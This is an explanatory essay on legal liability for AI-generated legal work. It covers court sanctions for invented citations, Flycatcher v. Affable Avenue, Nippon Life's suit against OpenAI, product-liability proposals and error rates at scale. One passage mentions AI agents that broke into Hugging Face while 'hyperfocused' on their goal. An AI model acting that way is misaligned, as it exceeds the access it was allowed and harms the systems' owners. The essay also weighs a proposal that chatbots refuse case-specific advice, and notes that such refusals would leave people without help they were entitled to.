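Courts seldom order a firm to look for other affected cases. Only one of the 50 most recent decisions on Charlotin's page at the end of May 2026 lists an audit among the sanctions. In *Haddock*, a family case in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, a lawyer's filing contained an invented case and a misdescribed one. The court ordered an audit of the firm's knowledge base, along with a financial penalty and a referral to the bar. If the knowledge base holds earlier filings, an audit could find others that cite the same invented case.

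A recall at the debt-recovery service would begin by stopping the agent from rejecting any more claims as too old. Staff would then go through the original messages of every client whose claim the agent had rejected for that reason, and recalculate the deadlines without using the agent's notes. They should start with the deadlines about to expire, because a client with three weeks left needs a phone call that day. Clients with two years left can wait for a letter. Staff should also check settlements, because some clients may have accepted a low offer after hearing that most of their claim had expired.

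The sooner the service finds the fault, the more claims it can still save. If the fault affects one case in 1,000, random samples of 300 cases a month will take almost four months on average to include an affected case, and some deadlines may pass in the meantime.

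## Who answers for unreviewed legal work

Once the debt-recovery service has traced every client whose claim its agent wrongly rejected, somebody has to compensate those who have since missed the deadline to sue. If solicitors run the service, these clients can claim against the firm and its insurer, but it is unsettled whether anyone would owe them compensation if a general chatbot had given them the same advice.

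The main duties fall on six parties:

| Party | Main duty | Who enforces it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who signs | To look into the law and facts behind each filing | Judges, usually after another lawyer complains | Omissions, contracts and letters |
| Supervising firm | To have measures that keep its staff within the rules | Professional regulators and judges | Any limit on the share of work that may be wrong |
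| Client | To accept the consequences of its lawyer's acts | Judges | Whether the client could have known |
| Self-represented litigant | To make the same inquiry as a lawyer | Judges | Whether the litigant is able to |
| AI developer | Not to advertise deceptively; other duties are unsettled | Consumer regulators, and perhaps courts | Most harm to the user's opponents |
| Legal regulator | To decide who may offer legal services, and on what terms | Legislators and courts | General chatbots, which have no licence to lose |

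### The lawyer who signs

In American federal courts, the signing lawyer's duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose, such as delay; that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it; that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation; and that its denials of the other side's claims are justified. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite.

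These certifications cover only what a paper asserts, so the £400 claim that the plumber's agent drafted would satisfy all four even though it omits the £1,600 boiler. Rule 11 also doesn't apply to a contract or a settlement letter that never reaches a court. A client can sue the lawyer for negligence over a mistake in one of those documents, but only after noticing it.

Judges don't always penalise everything the rule covers. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for invented citations. He did not count real cases with "completely mischaracterized" holdings, although he called such citations grossly misleading. A Connecticut judge was stricter in *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn*. According to Sugar's *A Spoonful Of Sugar*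 (2026), the lawyer in that case had to pay $3,500 and faced a referral to the state bar over four false quotations and four misdescribed holdings.

### The firm behind the signature

Under Rule 11, a law firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by its lawyers or employees. Firms also have duties under professional rules, which each state adapts from the American Bar Association's model rules. Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to have measures that give "reasonable assurance" that its lawyers follow the rules. A supervisor who learns of a violation in time to limit the harm and does nothing is personally responsible for it. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for work by people who aren't lawyers. The Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies both rules to generative AI. It calls on managers to set clear policies on AI use and on supervisors to make reasonable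 efforts to see that staff comply.

Lawyers can't avoid responsibility for a filing by blaming their staff. In *McCormick v. Texakoma*, a Texas case described in National Law Review's *HOLY SANCTIONS!*, a lawyer said that a law clerk had drafted a response with an invented case and that a paralegal had filed the wrong version. She couldn't say for certain whether the clerk had used AI, because the clerk had left the firm. In June 2026 the judge fined the lawyer and publicly reprimanded her.

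The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two High Court judges heard two cases together. In the first, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against the council. She denied using AI. In the second, a claim for about £89 million, a solicitor relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to nonexistent cases. He hadn't checked the research, which his client had done with AI tools. The judges called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

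They referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators and listed the penalties available for such conduct, from a public warning to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. They also said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, even if they had signed nothing, had to take practical measures against misuse, and that courts would ask in future cases whether those leaders had done so. This gives an English judge a reason to examine how the firm works as well as the faulty document, but only after that document has come to light.

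### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The harshest known penalty for a lawyer's unchecked AI citations fell on his client. The toy company Flycatcher had sued about twenty businesses and people in a New York federal court over trademark infringement and the sale of stolen goods. Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of them, Affable Avenue, asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the claims.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* of 5 February 2026 describes how the lawyer prepared the brief. He said he found cases through Google, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review: he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then ran the brief "through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered free access to Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he hadn't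 had time to go.

Even after three rounds of software review, 14 of the 60 cases Feldman cited didn't exist, and the brief attributed false quotations to several real ones. Feldman suggested that the checking programs had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that AI had invented the citations and that he had failed to verify them.

Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found the errors within two days. He sent Feldman a list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull then told the court himself.

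Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His answer mentioned the scribes of the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and contained a quotation supposedly from *Mata v. Avianca*. The words came from an article on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm behind the Illinois brief. In August, while waiting for a hearing on his conduct, Feldman submitted a further brief with another nonexistent case, which MacMull also caught.

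A judge in that court generally weighs five factors before ending a case as a penalty: bad faith, harm to others, whether there is a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected the misconduct, and whether it is likely to recur. Failla found that all five weighed against Feldman. She concluded that he had acted in bad faith because he either knew his method would probably produce false citations or avoided finding out. She struck out Affable's motion and entered default judgment against the company. She will set the damages after the claims against the other defendants end.

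National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman himself to pay $38,877.59 for the work of exposing him. The request was for $43,086.59, with fees at $575 an hour. She cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. These figures imply about 73 hours of work. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) adds that he had given the other lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

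### Whether the penalty fell on the right person

Failla cited *Link v. Wabash* (1962), in which the Supreme Court held that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. The Court reasoned that a client chooses the lawyer, and that the opponent would otherwise suffer for the lawyer's failures. Here the opponent was Flycatcher, which had done nothing to deserve more delay.

But Failla didn't find that Affable had done anything wrong either. Rule 11 forbids judges to fine a represented client for its lawyer's unfounded legal arguments, but the ban covers only monetary sanctions, so a judge could still take away Affable's whole defence. Failla also relied on the court's inherent power to punish bad faith, which doesn't depend on Rule 11.

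Failla had warned in August that default judgment was possible. But courts normally communicate with a represented party through its lawyer, and the opinion doesn't establish whether Feldman passed the warning on. Failla wrote that she had considered lesser penalties, but she didn't discuss giving Affable a deadline to find another lawyer. That would have stopped Feldman's filings and made Flycatcher wait a few more weeks. Together with the fee award, such a deadline would probably have been fairer, unless Affable knew what Feldman was doing.

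The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says that Affable could presumably now sue Feldman for malpractice. To win more than a token sum, Affable would generally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result. It would then have to collect the money from Feldman, who had already been given a discount because of his limited means. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

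Other judges have tried to divide the blame by conduct. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the lawyer had cited 23 fabricated authorities across five filings. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court fined him $5,000 for the fabrications, and fined him and his client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. In the *LiveVideo* case, described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, the plaintiff's lawyer had let other people file papers through his court login, and the judge made the company and the lawyer jointly liable for the penalty. The client in *LeTennier* had filed several motions himself, and *LiveVideo* was part of a long campaign of vexatious lawsuits, so both clients were more at fault than Affable apparently was.

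People without lawyers answer alone for what they file. Rule 11 applies to them too, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, so a judge can expect less of them. Sugar mentions *Booker v. U.S. Bank*, an August 2026 case in which a self-represented litigant consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations. The litigant had checked the law with the same kind of tool that got it wrong.

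### How courts find out

National Law Review reports that Failla approved the fee award partly because courts depend on lawyers to point out the other side's false citations. The article suggests that such awards could encourage lawyers to check their opponents' citations. But the incentive is weak, because a lawyer who checks 60 citations and finds nothing wrong gets no award, and MacMull's side waited more than 15 months for a reduced award.

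Opponents also can't catch errors in time if the court acts before hearing from them. In the New York bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion on 9 April that asked the court to grant some relief *ex parte*, meaning without first hearing the other side. Nine days later the firm apologised to the judge for invented citations, misquoted authorities and other mistakes in the motion. Solicitor News' *Sullivan & Cromwell admits AI-generated errors in New York bankruptcy case* indicates that opposing lawyers had found the errors. If the court had granted the *ex parte* relief in the meantime, the order could have taken effect before anyone checked the motion.

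The firm had rules that should have prevented this, but it admitted that it hadn't followed them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that the firm's standard review also missed the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm then re-read all its filings in the case and found no other errors that it attributed to AI. Rule 11 didn't require the firm to check its other cases, where the same lapse could have occurred.

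Many judges now want to know about AI use in advance, and Sugar counts 797 court orders on the subject. Disclosure rules require filers to say that AI helped write a document, while verification rules require them to state that a person has checked it. For example, a local rule of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a certificate of human review in 2023 but dropped it in 2024. By June 2026, Sugar reports, the same court was complaining that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

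Lawyers don't always know whether AI was used in a brief, so disclosure can't reliably show a judge which briefs to examine first. The lawyer in *Texakoma* wasn't sure whether her clerk had used AI, and Danuta Dec's lawyer thought she had copied the invented cases from an older brief. As more lawyers use AI for some part of their work, the notice will also appear on nearly every brief and do little to help the judge choose among them. A statement that the lawyer has verified the brief mostly repeats what Rule 11 already requires. Feldman could have signed one, since he claimed to have checked his last brief case by case.

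A more useful rule might require lawyers to attach the cited page of every authority. The *Texakoma* judge did something similar when he ordered the lawyer to come to court with copies of her cases. A filer can't easily attach a case that doesn't exist, and the judge can compare a quotation with its source in seconds, but the rule wouldn't catch a defence that the filing left out.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

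Nippon Life's suit over the Dela Torre filings tests whether a developer answers for legal work its chatbot produces. The insurer seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. It alleges unauthorized practice of law, interference with its settlement contract, and abuse of the legal process.

Illinois bars any "person" from practising law without a licence. Nippon Life cites decisions that define practice to include giving legal advice and preparing legal papers, and argues that OpenAI does both through ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing in a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* that ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use any "legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to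 represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate.

Kalish points out that a friend who had given her the same help would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for self-represented litigants covers only the litigants themselves. He also notes that a second Illinois statute, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services. It seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon Life didn't rely on it. If Nippon Life loses this claim, another plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 act.

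The parties also argue over what OpenAI allowed. Nippon Life alleges in its complaint that the company did not prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, nine months after Dela Torre's motion to reopen her case. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) dates the change to October 2024, before the motion. The complaint's date is more likely to be right, since the article is discussing the complaint. In that case, Dela Torre would not have broken the rule when she asked for the motion.

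The contract claim requires proof that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced her to breach it. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts likely words and can't know or intend anything. Nippon Life answers that it is suing the company, not the chatbot. It argues that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. It also points out that OpenAI described the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI responds that persistence isn't the same as desiring an outcome.

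The Hugging Face account is weak evidence because it concerns different agents on a different task, and even an agent with goals of its own wouldn't show that anybody at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement. The monitoring allegation is more relevant, but Nippon Life describes systems that look for harmful content, abuse and errors. Scanning messages for abuse doesn't give OpenAI's staff knowledge of every contract in them.

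Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as a legal aid while describing it as a mere word predictor. The two positions are partly compatible, since a legal textbook also helps people without intending anything. But the comparison fails for the alleged conversation, because a textbook doesn't read a letter and tell its owner that her lawyer is manipulating her.

### Chatbots as defective products

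Stanford Law School's article proposes basing liability on defective product design instead. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. For a chatbot, the proposed alternative would refuse to draw conclusions about a user's own case, warn users about information it lacks, such as local court rules, and log its legal answers. Independent examiners would certify the design before release. Courts wouldn't have to decide whether software can practise law or intend harm, and they would judge the design all users share rather than individual conversations.

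Nippon Life used a similar argument in its reply to OpenAI's motion, but its complaint contains no product liability claim. Such a claim would face a long-standing obstacle, since American courts usually don't let people recover financial losses caused by a defective product unless it also injured someone or damaged other property. Nippon Life's loss consists of legal bills. The article acknowledges that no court has yet applied the doctrine to generative AI in this setting.

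The proposed refusals would also do harm. A chatbot couldn't tell a debt defendant when she has to respond or that an earlier payment is a defence, because both are conclusions about her own case. The refusals would protect some people from filing bad motions, but others would lose their cases by default. Answering with a warning would be better, but a good warning is harder to specify in a certificate than a refusal.

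As of 9 October 2026, the court had not decided OpenAI's motion to dismiss. A ruling for Nippon Life on that motion would mean only that its allegations, if true, are enough to support a legal claim.

### Advertising and impersonation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, has already acted against DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI's output was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

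The order covers the whole service rather than one bad letter, so it comes closer than a Rule 11 sanction to making a company measure its errors. But the obligation depends on the advertising, so a company that never compares its chatbot to a lawyer doesn't need evidence for that comparison, even if many people use the chatbot in place of a lawyer.

When Nippon Life sued in March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Under the text then before the Senate, a provider couldn't avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot. Dela Torre might have had a claim if such a law had applied to her, but Nippon Life probably wouldn't have, because it was her opponent and not a user.

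### Licences for firms and rules for software

A client of Garfield.Law has more protection than a ChatGPT user. The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for the firm's work and requires a firm set up as a limited company to carry at least £3 million of insurance for each claim. If the plumber lost his £1,600 through the firm's mistake, he could complain to the Legal Ombudsman without going to court. The Ombudsman can award up to £50,000.

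The SRA can't impose these conditions on a general chatbot. English law reserves only a few activities for authorised people, including the conduct of litigation, and anyone may give ordinary legal advice. A developer without insurance or a named solicitor can therefore offer much the same advice as an authorised firm. A customer sued through Garfield also has less protection, because a lawyer generally owes a duty of care to the client and not the opponent.

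American states, by contrast, usually forbid unlicensed legal advice, and most also forbid anyone but lawyers to own a law firm or share its fees. A software company therefore can't simply apply for a licence as Garfield did. Arizona dropped the ownership rule in 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners. Utah opened a regulatory "sandbox" in 2020, where companies could try new kinds of legal service under supervision. They had to report regularly on the services they provided and the complaints they received. Those reports let a regulator calculate a rate of harm, but only of harm that clients noticed.

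The European Union's AI Act regulates software by its purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that help judicial authorities research facts and law and apply the law to a case, and similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution. Tools that help a party or its lawyer aren't on that part of the list. Under the Act, a program that summarised the plumber's claim for a judge would need risk management, activity logs and human oversight, but the agent that wrote the claim generally wouldn't.

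There is good reason to regulate courts more strictly, since a judge's decision binds both sides. But in a default case the claim may get no close review, and the claimant's software then effectively determines the result. A law that covers only the judge's tools would miss that software.

### One filing or ten thousand

Most of these duties concern a single document. Suppose a debt collector's lawyer has 10,000 claims ready to sign and learns from an audit that 2% of the claims her agent prepares are wrong. Each is 98% likely to be right, so she might honestly certify any one of them after a modest check, but she knows that about 200 are wrong. Rule 11 doesn't state how low the error rate has to be before she can sign them all. Failla's test for bad faith doesn't settle it either, because it depends on whether the lawyer knew of a high probability of error, which is low for any one claim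 but close to certainty for the batch.

Formal Opinion 512 comes closer to an answer. It suggests that a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate needn't read every contract in the full set. But it doesn't specify how many contracts to test or how accurate the summaries must be. Even if a test on 30 contracts found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

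The lawyer in the example would also have been safer without the audit, because its results are evidence of what she knew and an opponent might obtain them. A duty to report incidents could make this worse unless honest reports carry some protection. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar system for legal work would record the AI model, the template, the type of error and how many other cases used the same version. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, to report serious incidents. A company that builds a debt-recovery agent on someone else's model would usually be in neither group.

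Insurers have more reason than judges to care about error rates, because they pay for every successful claim. They could make sampling audits and re-testing after updates a condition of cover. But they don't see every error, since clients who don't discover a mistake never make a claim. Insurers also face the risk of many claims at once, but English solicitors' policies allow them to treat claims that arise from one act or omission as a single claim. If a court saw the wrong deadline rule as one act, all the affected clients might have to share £3 million, which would cover 1,875 people at £1,600 each.

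A duty to notify everyone affected would help those who don't know they have lost anything. English solicitors already have to tell clients when something has gone wrong and explain the likely impact. American lawyers must tell a current client about a serious mistake, but the American Bar Association concluded in 2018 that the duty doesn't extend to former clients. A client who dropped a claim because the agent wrongly described it as expired may well be a former client by the time anyone notices the mistake.

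Under the Association's model rules, a lawyer who learns that she made a false statement of material fact to a court must correct it, but only until the case ends. A default judgment can become final within weeks. If an audit a year later found the 140 wrong judgments from the earlier example, the collector's lawyer would generally have no duty under that rule to tell the court or the opposing parties who are paying those judgments.
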